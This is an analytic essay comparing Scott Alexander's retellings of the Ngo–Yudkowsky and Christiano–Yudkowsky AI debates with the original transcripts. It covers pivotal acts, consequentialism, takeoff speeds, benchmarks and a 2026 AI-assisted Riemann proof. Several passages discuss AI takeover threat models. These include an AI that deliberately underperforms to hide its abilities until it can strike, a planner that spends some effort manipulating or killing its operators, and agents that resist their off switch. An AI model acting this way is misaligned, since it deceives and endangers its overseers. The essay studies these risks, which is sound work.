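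Ngo argued from human evolution. Our ancestors had to survive in a harsh physical world, in groups that rewarded power. Genes carry very little of what parents know, so every child has to learn it again, and Ngo thought this had made humans better at unfamiliar tasks. Training a network on mathematics applies much less of this pressure. Evolution also did very little to adapt human brains to science. Ngo concluded that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

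Yudkowsky accepted more of this than the retelling suggests. He agreed about the genes and the environment, and said the conclusion about Einstein was, in a broad sense, literally true. He thought an AI at the level of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. But he expected anyone who didn't know what science and conquest have in common to overestimate how far an AI could get with only one of them. Ngo replied that people also make the opposite mistake, lumping abilities together until they learn the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who didn't know about eyes and ears would expect anything that could see to also hear.

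Ngo thought an AI could have a little or a lot of the ability to act on the world, depending on its training data. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the machinery needed to produce any at all. He compared it to asking people in the sixteenth century for mRNA vaccines, and said that asking for one is not much different from asking for millions.

Ngo's most concrete example was an agent that runs excellent experiments for a few days and then forgets what it is doing, because nobody trained it to have a long-term memory. Yudkowsky's own list of ways to reduce the danger included a similar measure, limiting how much an AI can attend to at once. But he recalled that the language model Transformer-XL was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (short pieces of text) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo was right that an AI can reason well without being able to stay coherent over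 long tasks, but models soon learned to do both, largely because developers trained them to.

### Alignment research as the pivotal act

Within minutes after Yudkowsky argued for a pivotal act, Ngo proposed one of his own, which was to use AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can.

Yudkowsky thought solving alignment was among the worst jobs to give an AI, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo said this seemed to be a crux for him. Yudkowsky hoped to survive by using a superintelligence only to engineer nanosystems, which he considered lethally dangerous but less so than the alternatives. The retelling leaves out this dispute over which job to give the AI. In it, the two men agree on the job and disagree about whether a tool could do it.

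They compared science with proving theorems, and both thought that proving theorems was less likely to lead to an AI that takes over the world. Yudkowsky gave three reasons why science is harder to do safely. People have to understand and judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it often has to design experiments, which means searching for actions with particular consequences. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would avoid the last problem. Yudkowsky granted that this really would be less dangerous. He said he could build a very safe rock if a rock could save the world, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only this kind of analysis.

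Yudkowsky's reply to the tool AI proposal is that any planner good enough to save the world already has the dangerous structure. Ngo could accept this and still ask how much useful work AIs will do before they can plan that well.

Two of Yudkowsky's other replies come closer, and Alexander uses neither. Yudkowsky said the danger lies in how hard the AI has to work to find the plan. He wrote a one-line program that safely printed a high-level plan for saving the world, which was to tell Ngo to do it. He also said that finding a plan humans couldn't have found takes a system that understands a great deal about reality.

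Alexander's quotations from this exchange end with the remark about the shell command. About ten minutes after that remark, Ngo asked whether training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanomachines while spending 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought.

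This reply is strong if the job is designing nanomachines, but its force against alignment research depends on what the research involves. Yudkowsky attacked the version that solves the whole problem, which takes more knowledge of human psychology than, for example, looking for faults in a small network. He had not refuted the forecast, but Ngo didn't develop a more modest version or name a job that was both safe enough and sufficient. Ngo admitted that he hadn't been very specific and said he should think about which pivotal acts he was willing to defend.

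### Obedience and paperclips

Late in the first session, Ngo suggested that "something like deontology" might come naturally to minds. Deontology is the view that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results. He thought an AI's rough goal could as easily be obedience as making paperclips, the standard example of a pointless goal that an AI might pursue even if it harmed everyone.

Yudkowsky asked why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. He answered that the world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour. Someone who looks at the situation and searches for a good action can cope with that, but a rulebook would need an impossibly large number of rules to do as well.

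Ngo agreed and apologised for putting his claim far too generally, but he had already narrowed it. He wasn't proposing to replace the search with rules. He wanted to know why a high-level goal about outcomes should be more natural than one about conduct. The argument about rulebooks isn't an answer to that question, since an AI could search for good actions and still rule some of them out.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was following the talks, gave another reason to care about such limits. He thought people prefer others to follow rules, even at some loss of competence, because rule-followers are easier to predict and trust.

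Yudkowsky said there were basic structural reasons why training an AI to pursue paperclips would be much easier than training it to obey, but he put off explaining them. When the talks resumed on 8 September, Ngo suggested starting with a different topic. The closest Yudkowsky came to explaining them was a remark about designing an agent that lets people press its off switch without trying to make them press it. He said that people who attempt this keep failing, and that only repeated failure might teach them why such an agent goes against the structure of things that are good at optimising. Alexander leaves all of this out, so his readers never encounter the possibility of an AI that pursues goals within limits it has learned to respect.

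### Abstractions and advance predictions

Near the end of the 8 September session, Ngo said that Yudkowsky's claims about consequentialism went wrong in much the same way as his older claims about AI improving itself. He thought both "defer too much to one very high-level abstraction". Soares suggested starting the next talk with this point, and Ngo and Yudkowsky took it up about a week later. Alexander cut Ngo's original remark, but the later argument wasn't in the transcript he was retelling.

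Yudkowsky had once stressed self-improvement, but AI then advanced a long way through larger networks and more computing power. Ngo suspected that the concept of consequentialism could mislead in the same way. It might describe very powerful systems correctly and still be a poor guide to the years before they exist, when other factors matter more.

Yudkowsky said his old argument had been correct but about the wrong subject. He compared this to a company that worries about serving a million users but fails earlier because it can't hire programmers, even though nothing was wrong with its ideas about serving users. Ngo pointed out that a forecast also needs the premise that nothing else will make the abstraction less relevant, and that adding this premise makes the argument incorrect. Yudkowsky accepted this and said it was better to state such premises aloud.

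Yudkowsky also said he already allowed for surprises, which he called miracles. MIRI's index, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, explains the word as a "positive model violation", a good outcome that Yudkowsky's picture of the world doesn't predict. Ngo had thought it meant something with a negligible chance of happening. When asked how likely a miracle was to save us, Yudkowsky said less than 10%, largely because humanity seemed unprepared to take advantage of one. Ngo then said he was much less sure how far they disagreed about AI cognition.

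Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed more sharply about expected utility theory. In this theory, an agent evaluates each action by multiplying how much it wants each possible outcome by the outcome's probability given that action, then adding up the results. It takes the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thinks that anything good at getting results must behave roughly like this, whether or not it does the calculation. Ngo asked which successful predictions the theory had made. He said that people easily overrate a theory that elegantly fits facts they already know, and that advance prediction is almost the only reliable protection against this.

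Yudkowsky gave the example of the Apollo programme, in which creatures that evolved on the savanna went to the moon. He also said the theory predicts that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a rule that stops them from making it. When Ngo found this too obvious to count, Yudkowsky compared him to someone who refuses to credit evolutionary psychology with explaining why people enjoy sex, because everybody knew that already. He added that there are only two major examples of intelligence so far, natural selection and humans, and that anyone who declines to reason from them will rely on some other theory without admitting it.

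Much of this is reasonable, since a simple theory can be true and useful even if its predictions sound like common sense. But Ngo also believed that people want some things more than others, so those predictions can't show whether he or Yudkowsky was right. They disagreed about whether training will produce strong, general pursuit of goals before AIs have done the most useful work. Yudkowsky did predict that a network trained until it solves many new problems will weigh outcomes and probabilities in roughly this way. Ngo had asked for predictions that had already succeeded, and in 2021 this one was still untested.

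Yudkowsky's other defence was that he had already lowered his confidence to allow for the missing evidence. If this were thermodynamics, he said, he would declare the perpetual motion machine impossible and stop debating. Without such a theory, he was like someone lost in a forest who guesses where north is and walks that way without pretending to have a map. Ngo answered that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so weaknesses in the theory that they were lost were relevant.

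Yudkowsky later complained that Ngo hadn't held Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* to the same standard, although by his account much of it explains why its theories shouldn't be expected to fit even past data. His complaint about consistency was fair, but it didn't supply the prediction Ngo wanted.

When Ngo pressed him for nearer-term forecasts, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised by online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation, and companion chatbots soon became common. He also wrote that he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised, but in November he softened this to a very tentative guess. Driverless taxis have since carried paying passengers, so the guess was wrong, though he had never claimed that his theory implied it.

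### Ngo's written case and the Riemann hypothesis

Ngo stated his beliefs most fully in the document of 25 September, which he and Yudkowsky published with comments from several readers. He began by noting that programs had mastered chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and protein folding with much less generality than people had thought necessary. He expected this to continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, at programming and other white-collar jobs, and at many kinds of research.

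He also rejected a sharp line between memorising patterns and understanding. He argued that a network has to start representing what patterns have in common to memorise more and more of them, and that if the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of the world. He admitted he had come to this view only after seeing the GPT models. Yudkowsky called the point about memorising correct, but said it didn't follow that models built like GPT could reach human depth.

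Ngo attributed humans' large advantage over chimpanzees to bigger brains, small adaptations for learning from others, and a rich culture. AIs train on human culture from the start, so he did not expect them to make a similar jump in ability. He then imagined a species as generally intelligent as chimpanzees, but with instincts as well suited to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees' are to physical survival. He claimed this species would be superhuman at scientific research. By the same reasoning, an AI trained only to answer questions would have difficulty using its intelligence to influence the world.

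Beth Barnes, one of the readers, doubted the last step. She wrote that predicting the world and influencing it may have far more in common than living as a chimpanzee and doing science do. Her objection weakens the analogy without relying on Yudkowsky's theory.

Ngo attributed most of the risk of catastrophe to open-ended reinforcement learning, in which an AI earns rewards for reaching long-term goals in rich environments. He thought this was a long way off because feedback from the real world is slow and good artificial environments are hard to make. Yudkowsky disagreed about the environments because setting a hard problem usually takes less effort than solving it. Developers have since trained models on increasingly long tasks, which suggests that Ngo overestimated the difficulty of making environments, although long software tasks are still bounded.

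Ngo had assumed Yudkowsky didn't expect superhuman theorem-proving and research before disaster. Yudkowsky corrected him: "I'm pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends." He was "not so fine" with an AI designing nanomachinery that could be built by factories made of proteins. He called these different orders of problem, and said it was no coincidence that only nanomachinery offered a path to a pivotal act.

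In a later talk, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the difference. Yudkowsky argued that inventing nanotechnology means forming new concepts in a field where real tests are expensive, full simulations are impossible and examples are too few to train on. He asked why a system able to do that wouldn't also notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself. Ngo found this fairly persuasive. It made him more sympathetic to the idea of a sudden jump, but also made him expect AGI later, with more time for useful narrow systems. He then predicted that mathematics is like Go and "can be done shallowly". Yudkowsky had the same sense, though he thought mathematics might be less shallow than Go.

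On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), from the news site Understanding AI, reported that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge as saying that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

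Mathematics came first, as both men expected, since no AI is known to have designed the nanomachinery Yudkowsky described. Ngo deserves more credit for the forecast because he had predicted superhuman theorem-proving, while Yudkowsky had said only that his view allowed for a proof like this one.

The proof is weaker evidence that mathematics can be done *shallowly*. In the first session, Ngo imagined an AI trained specially to prove theorems, and Yudkowsky imagined a shallow mind with an enormous memory and a deep search. Claude is a general model that also writes software and works as an agent, so its success doesn't show that a system with little generality could have found the proof. That success fits at least as well with Yudkowsky's view that abilities tend to arrive together.

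It also reveals little about the danger, because Yudkowsky considered proofs that a computer can check a relatively safe kind of output. On the first day, he said that if aliens would trade an aligned superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of another famous conjecture, there would be a plausible way to save the world. The two views differ over an AI that invents a new field of engineering, where experiments are slow and no program can check the answer, but remains poor at understanding and manipulating people.

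### What governments might do

Ngo's hopes also rested on politics, which appears only briefly in the transcript Alexander reviewed. Ngo mentioned two possible pivotal acts. AI might help monitor every AGI project closely enough for the United States and China to work together without fearing that the other was racing in secret, or it might produce arguments and demonstrations alarming enough to make leaders slow things down. Yudkowsky thought no politically feasible amount of monitoring would work for long. He equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst thing to try to align. Ngo let the matter drop, saying he knew more about cognition and that geopolitics was sensitive to discuss in public.

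Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to how governments might respond to AI in the second conversation. Yudkowsky thought cooperation on the level of the hotline between Washington and Moscow was roughly the most anyone could hope for, and that any given government would more likely than not make no effective preparations. He cited the American regulator that had stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests. Ngo replied that the pandemic could also show governments restricting new technologies at enormous cost to avoid small risks. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic. Ngo said it wasn't his main prediction, and that he was showing how selectively Yudkowsky drew lessons. He asked who had foreseen the severe lockdowns, and Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't.

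In the written case, Ngo ranked past efforts by how much "competent power" governments had applied, from the bans on chemical and biological weapons at the low end, through climate policy and the Apollo programme, to the world wars. He guessed, calling it wild speculation, that the United States and China could stop any other country from leading in AI with about as much effort as the weapons bans took. Yudkowsky thought it would take an effort closer to that of the First World War, because countries would have to give up a very profitable technology. Carl Shulman, another commenter, added that the ban on biological weapons had failed completely, since the Soviet Union signed it and then built the largest bioweapons programme in history.

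But Shulman also pointed out that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain, including the machines of one company, ASML. He guessed that replacing it would take more than two years but less than ten. This moved Yudkowsky somewhat towards thinking that governments could control AI chips, though he still expected this to take a huge effort.

Ngo thought governments and wider society would probably put as much competent effort into AI risk as they had into fighting Covid. He thought it possible but unlikely that they would match the effort on climate change. By the end of the document he had decided that even this much effort didn't justify the optimism about governance he had started the debate with. Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism had convinced him less than he expected, but overall he now thought the risk from AI was higher than he had before.

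## April 2022: the takeoff debate retold through economic growth and evolution

In April, Alexander turned from what kind of AI people will build to how much warning they will get. Christiano expected AI to change the economy visibly for years before it became overwhelming, while Yudkowsky expected economic figures to look ordinary until shortly before the end. Alexander explained the disagreement using growth rates, apes and a graph of language models, and he rearranged events much more than he had in January.

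### A conversation across three and a half years

Alexander warned readers that he was merging his sources, but he doesn't date the answers he quotes. Christiano published *Takeoff Speeds* on 24 February 2018, and Yudkowsky wrote his comments on it on 14 September 2021. The argument about language models took place in readers' comments that November, after MIRI had published the transcript.

In Alexander's retelling, the exchange about chimpanzees reads like a conversation in three turns. Yudkowsky first uses the leap from chimpanzees to humans as an example of sudden progress. Alexander writes that Christiano "admits this analogy is awkward for his position", then introduces a quotation with "He answers": "Chimp evolution is not primarily selecting for making and using technology". He introduces the next quotation with "Eliezer answers", and it begins "Chimps are nearly useless because they're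 not general".

Christiano himself brought up the chimpanzees in 2018, as an objection he expected. He summed up his response as "chimps are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful". In his opening, Yudkowsky copies that sentence but changes the reason. Alexander doesn't quote Christiano's version, so his readers miss the parallel.

The merging also puts Christiano at a disadvantage. Yudkowsky cites GPT-3 and MuZero, which didn't exist when Christiano wrote the essay, and a reader who misses the dates may think Christiano ignored them. Yudkowsky also gets the last quoted word on the chimpanzees, because Christiano wrote his essay in 2018, three years before Yudkowsky's comments. Alexander partly makes up for this by weighing the arguments himself.

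Alexander makes the gap between Yudkowsky's comments and Christiano's replies seem longer than it was. He describes the two "taking potshots at each other from a distance" until somebody finally got them into the same chat room. According to the timestamps, Yudkowsky posted his last comments on the essay at 21:31, and Christiano began replying at 22:15 the same evening.

### The output-doubling test

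Christiano made his view testable by predicting that world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

An economy that doubles in *n* years grows by an average of 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year, which gives these rates:

| Time to double | Average growth per year |
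|---|---|
| 25 years (Alexander's figure for the present) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

China's economy grew by an average of roughly 10% a year over its three fastest decades, so even the gentle stage of Christiano's scenario would be far outside experience. When Alexander wrote, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's scenario a 69% chance.

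The prediction needs the word "complete" because it requires the four-year doubling to end before the one-year doubling begins. Without that requirement, the prediction would be trivially true, since output that doubles in one year has normally at least doubled over the four years that include it. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling, which gives people six years between the start of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling.

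Alexander explains the test well but wrongly describes slow takeoff as a "gradual exponential curve". Christiano was describing hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. In exponential growth the doubling time never changes, so an economy that doubles every 25 years would keep doubling every 25 years.

The name "slow" is also misleading. Christiano argued in the essay that slow takeoff means AI affects the world *sooner*, because weaker systems already matter a great deal. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect more years between 2021 and the large effects. Alexander leaves that dispute out, but he returned to the name in a later post, *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson. In the model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic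 value, to 100%, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which also has perfectly continuous slopes.

Christiano expected gradual change for two main reasons. First, before anyone can build an impressive machine, somebody can usually build a slightly worse one that is still worth having. Second, most technologies have improved gradually, as Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and the blogger Nintil have documented. Alexander supplies their examples himself because Christiano gave few.

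Yudkowsky thought the first reason confused ingredients with results. He argued that if it were right, some forerunner of Amazon with nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas should now be worth a tenth as much as Amazon, and a near-copy of Bitcoin should have appeared a year earlier and handled a tenth of the transactions. These are good counterexamples to a universal rule, but Christiano needed only a strong tendency across AI as a whole, where many well-funded teams are looking for improvements. A single company can easily jump ahead of its rivals without the whole industry's output jumping.

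Alexander explains why takeoff speed matters. In a slow takeoff, researchers can test systems a little below human level and governments have time to act, but no single group controls the outcome. In a fast takeoff, researchers must work out the theory of alignment before they can test it, and whoever builds the first system controls what happens. So people who expect a slow takeoff should put more effort into influencing governments and companies, and those who expect a fast one should focus on getting the technical work right in advance.

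Yudkowsky was happy to argue against the four-year doubling if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days could count as the one-year doubling. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody dropped dead. Alexander allows for this by assuming that AIs measure growth after humanity is gone.

But Yudkowsky also thought the test was beside the point. In a scenario he imagined, a group uses a descendant of GPT to persuade voters to open their borders and allow more housing. World output doubles over four years, and then somebody builds an AGI that kills everyone. He concluded, "FINE. SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES". Alexander omits this story. It shows that Christiano could be right about world output without Yudkowsky being wrong about the danger.

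### Regulation, concealment and secret sauce

According to Alexander, Yudkowsky rejected the test because of "two contingent disagreements and two fundamental disagreements".

Alexander gives two contingent reasons why economic growth might not reflect what AI can do before it becomes dangerous. First, regulation delays the effects of technology. An AI might be able to drive a car years before governments allow it on the road, but the more dangerous AI that follows will act without permission. Second, a capable AI may hide what it can do. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best plan is to act less intelligent than it is for a year, which keeps economic growth lower than it could be until the AI attacks.

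Alexander doesn't number the fundamental disagreements, so readers have to work out which they are. The most likely candidates are the next two arguments, that some increases in brainpower cross a threshold and unlock many abilities at once, and that great inventions tend to need a "secret sauce", a new idea that makes something work for the first time, rather than a bigger version of what already exists.

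This sorting is Alexander's. In the transcript, Yudkowsky comes closest to a list when he attacks the claim that a slightly worse AI would have nearly as much effect on the world. He gives three reasons: a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability, the world responds abruptly to some small differences in ability, and AI can improve itself. Yudkowsky puts regulation and concealment together under the second reason, and Alexander saves the third for later.

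Later in the transcript he distinguishes three curves, for technology, cognition and the environment. He says that if all three were smooth, people could make a lot of money from a primitive version of any technology able to take over the world. Alexander's contingent objections are about the environment, and his fundamental ones are mostly about technology and cognition, so his sorting is a reasonable simplification.

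Calling the regulation argument "contingent" understates its importance, though. Yudkowsky could drop it and still believe that AI will kill everyone suddenly, but he would find it much harder to explain why useful AI wouldn't speed up growth first. He mentioned that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up nearly all the remaining time.

Alexander changes the concealment argument more. Yudkowsky was pointing out a jump in an AI's incentives. It has reason to wait while it can hide only 95% of what its actions mean, and to act once it is certain it can hide everything. He also thought the *operators* might keep quiet about an AI that could attract unwelcome attention but wasn't yet able to save the world. Alexander keeps only the AI's deceit and connects it to economic growth. That connection is weak, because an AI could write software or keep accounts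 very well while hiding only what it knows about weapons. To hold growth down, it would also have to do badly at the jobs its makers were training and selling it to do.

Alexander overstates Yudkowsky's view when he writes that Yudkowsky expects AI progress to be discontinuous "even on the fundamental level", like a nuclear bomb with no slightly worse bomb before it. Yudkowsky granted in the transcript that "physics is continuous" and that one can always find some part of the process that changed smoothly. In his own nuclear example, he said that an hour before the first reactor in Chicago could sustain a chain reaction, it almost could. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the successful plane's speed.

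So Yudkowsky thought that smooth progress in an AI's machinery could produce abrupt changes in what the AI does. Alexander had explained this correctly a few paragraphs earlier, using an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 earns a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. IQ isn't really a quantity that can triple, but the example represents Yudkowsky's view better than the bomb does.

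### Chimpanzees and the missing sales department

Yudkowsky's favourite example of abrupt change is the emergence of humans. In Alexander's account, evolution spent hundreds of millions of years making animals somewhat cleverer, and then a single step produced language, mathematics and spaceships. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase produced an animal that took over the world. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as GPT-2. Most such increases might bring ordinary improvements, until one brings a jump like the one that produced humans.

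The leap took about seven million years, which doesn't sound sudden, so Alexander rescales it to the length of AI history. He starts evolutionary history 500 million years ago, in the Cambrian period, and AI history in 1955, with the Dartmouth Conference. By his reckoning, seven million years of evolution correspond to about one year of AI research. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the economy, so there would be no time for a four-year doubling before human-level AI arrived.

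The arithmetic is correct: seven million is 1.4% of 500 million, and 1.4% of the 67 years from 1955 to 2022 is about 11 months. But the result depends almost entirely on the starting point he chooses. If he had started with the first primates, roughly 65 million years ago, the leap would correspond to about seven years of AI research, long enough for a four-year doubling. If he had started with the first life, more than 3.5 billion years ago, it would correspond to seven weeks at most. The comparison can't support either side, and Alexander calls it "very very unlikely and forced".

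Christiano answers that evolution wasn't optimising for technology. It selected chimpanzees for surviving and breeding as chimpanzees, which had little to do with science or building up a culture. Simple changes to their brains might have made them much better at both, but evolution wasn't selecting for such changes. Whatever a process optimises tends to improve gradually, while everything else can change abruptly. Developers will optimise AI for usefulness, so he expects its usefulness to improve gradually.

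Alexander quotes this argument with a marked cut in the middle. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique that Ngo wrote before the Discord conversations, prints the missing passage in full. In that passage, Christiano says that the traits evolution rewards can change quickly as a species and its surroundings change. Alexander's paraphrase includes this point but leaves out Christiano's explanation of why evolution didn't select for intelligence all along, given that it has plainly been good for humans. Christiano says that evolution can't look ahead, and that it acts mainly on individuals, who gain very little from passing on knowledge that makes their whole group powerful.

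To explain the argument, Alexander invents a company that designs brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When the chief executive remembers, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. From outside, the company seems to have gained an enormous new ability, though it had only been missing one simple part. Evolution could miss something like this for millions of years because it wasn't optimizing for the result. AI companies are very interested in improving their products, so they shouldn't miss such easy gains.

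This illustration, the best in the April retelling, shows how a small addition can have a huge effect, and why Christiano thought this would be rare in a competitive industry. But it makes the omission look easier to avoid than it might be, because every chief executive has already seen a sales department. Ngo suspected that nobody would have predicted the huge benefits of cultural learning for chimpanzees before seeing an example of it. Humans have also overlooked important things. For example, AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book on the limits of simple networks.

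Ngo divided Christiano's argument into two claims. He thought it roughly 50% likely that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and roughly 30% likely that humans will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement to AI. The argument requires both claims, so these figures give it at most a 30% chance of holding, or 15% if the claims are independent. Ngo stressed how uncertain all this was and said that writing the critique had moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff.

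He also suggested that culture might have been of little use to animals with less general ability. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill will pass along a chain of about ten animals on average before one gets it wrong. At 95%, the average chain is twice as long. A modest improvement in copying can therefore allow much more knowledge to accumulate, even if evolution has been rewarding copying from the start. This would hurt Christiano's case, because the gain is abrupt even though evolution didn't overlook anything.

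Ngo gave a 45% probability to the explanation that evolution had failed to select for culture, 40% to the idea that culture had been of little use, and 15% to the idea that it was too complex for other animals to acquire. The first is closer to Christiano's explanation. Selection could fail because language needs a listener as well as a speaker, and the listener has to be able to trust what it hears.

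Alexander adds that AI companies will develop abilities in a "well-rounded" way. Christiano's conclusion doesn't depend on that, for a reason Ngo mentions. People can fill the gaps in what an AI can do, whereas an animal must do everything for itself. An AI that is excellent at part of a job and very bad at the rest can still be worth paying for, so its economic value may rise fairly smoothly even if its abilities don't.

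Yudkowsky begins by partly agreeing. He says that if developers are trying to make AI general, the path to generality should look "at least somewhat different" from the one evolution took, and adds that GPT-3 and MuZero already covered many tasks in a shallow way. But he doesn't see how this justifies a confident forecast that AI will have moderate effects before overwhelming ones. Alexander fairly summarizes the passage he quotes, saying that Yudkowsky "sort of kind of grants Paul's point" and then turns to one of his own older papers.

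Alexander leaves out the most important argument, which comes a little further down the transcript. Yudkowsky argues that evolution produced humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to a chimpanzee-like animal, so there must be some small change in design that makes a mind much better in many fields at once. In his words, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". It doesn't matter for this argument what evolution was selecting for, because the change worked.

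The chimpanzee example is evidence about what kinds of minds are possible, as well as an analogy between two histories. Christiano's point about evolution's aims does little to weaken that evidence. Alexander complains that someone who wants to stop arguing by analogy should stop mentioning chimpanzees. His complaint is fair when Yudkowsky uses them to estimate how fast AI will develop, but it doesn't apply to their use as evidence about possible minds.

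We still can't infer from the argument when developers will find such a design. They might first build systems that are shallower than humans but good enough to transform the economy. Yudkowsky couldn't rule this out, and said that training by gradient descent, which makes many small corrections to a network, leads somewhat more in that direction than evolution did. So Alexander was right to give the chimpanzees little weight as evidence about speed, but they remain important evidence about what is possible, even after Christiano's reply.

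### Smooth benchmarks and abrupt abilities

Christiano assumed that developers would optimise for usefulness. But Ngo pointed out that they may have to train an AI on whatever they can measure and hope that useful abilities follow. GPT-3, for example, learned to predict text. If features that developers don't optimise for can change abruptly, as Christiano says, then so can a language model's usefulness.

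Near the end, Alexander covers readers' comments about this problem. Matthew Barnett posted a graph of progress on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text for testing language models. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, but Barnett thought ordinary progress would have reached the same score within a year or two. Alexander reports that the GPT models "mostly just continued the pre-existing trend", leaving out GPT-3's small jump above it.

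Gwern, the writer who had argued that tools would become agents, objected strongly. Gwern said that progress is made of stacked sigmoids, curves that rise steeply and then flatten. A long trend continues only if somebody finds a new method each time an old one runs out. Go programs, for example, had stalled before AlphaGo, so saying that AlphaGo merely continued a trend ignores the discovery that allowed the trend to continue.

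Alexander illustrates this well with the technology industry, whose profits came first from personal computers, then from smartphones and online shopping, and then from newer products. But he finds Gwern's point "not entirely related to the point under discussion". It seems unrelated because Alexander left out what Gwern was answering. Barnett had suggested that GPT-3 impressed people mainly because OpenAI was good at marketing, and asked for a better explanation. Gwern answered that OpenAI had barely publicised the paper and that people were impressed because just enlarging the model had kept working. Barnett then withdrew the word "marketing".

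Gwern's other objection was that the graph doesn't show which abilities a model will have at a given score. Nobody could have used the line to predict when a model would learn a new task from a few examples or be able to break into computers. In Alexander's invented example, an AI's score improves by one point a year from 100 to 80 while the AI remains useless, and at 79 it can take over the world.

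He then asks when AI will reach "Penn Treebank perplexity of 0.62", and guesses around 2027 from the graph. No model can do this, because perplexity can't go below 1. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 20 equally likely words. If *H* is the average number of bits needed to encode each word using the model's predictions, perplexity is 2^*H*. A perfect model needs zero bits, which gives a perplexity of 1.

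Alexander's figure makes sense as bits per *character*, which can fall below 1. Gwern uses that unit in the same comment, calling a model at 0.80 useful, one at 0.90 largely useless and one at 0.95 a toy. The published results are consistent with this reading. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 on this test and GPT-3 had 20.5, or 5.16 and 4.36 bits per word. Words in the collection average about 5.5 characters, counting the space, so the two models score roughly 0.94 and 0.79 bits per character. The graph almost certainly used this unit, and Alexander's 0.62 would be a perplexity of about 11. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, but it will confuse anyone who tries to check the 2027 forecast against published perplexities.

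A more serious omission is Barnett's reply. Researchers had asked people to rate whether a Google chatbot's answers were sensible and specific, and the ratings improved in almost a straight line as perplexity fell. So smooth benchmarks can track at least some of the qualities people care about. Barnett allowed that other abilities, perhaps arithmetic, might appear suddenly, but expected them to be less common. Gwern asked for an example of anyone who in 2018 had predicted what GPT-3 would be able to do at its size. Barnett had none, and answered that Gwern was asking for something much more specific than a prediction of its overall performance.

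Yudkowsky sided with Gwern and compared the gradualists' reasoning to a shell game. He said they point to a smooth trend underlying some abilities that arrive in jumps, then tell everyone to expect the abilities themselves to be smooth. Christiano replied that he was willing to predict the money AI earns, the jobs it does or its performance on any existing benchmark, and that Yudkowsky should suggest other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones.

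Alexander takes this further than Christiano did. He lists the destructiveness of the worst superweapon invented by AI among the things Christiano would expect to change gradually. Christiano had mentioned nothing like that, and it would be a poor choice for Christiano's argument, because a single new weapon can be far more destructive than any before it. The Hiroshima bomb was more than a thousand times as powerful as any ordinary bomb of the war.

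Christiano's offer was fair, since a theory about sudden change should be able to predict a specific sudden change. But it didn't answer Gwern, who wanted to know how anyone could use a smooth trend in scores to predict when a dangerous ability would appear.

### World output and benchmarks in late 2026

Christiano's test is still undecided. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025 put world growth at 3.2% for 2025 and forecast 3.1% for 2026. For a four-year doubling to have begun at the start of 2025, output would have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. Slow growth now is consistent with both men's views, because Christiano loses only if a one-year doubling comes first, and Yudkowsky also expected ordinary growth before the end.

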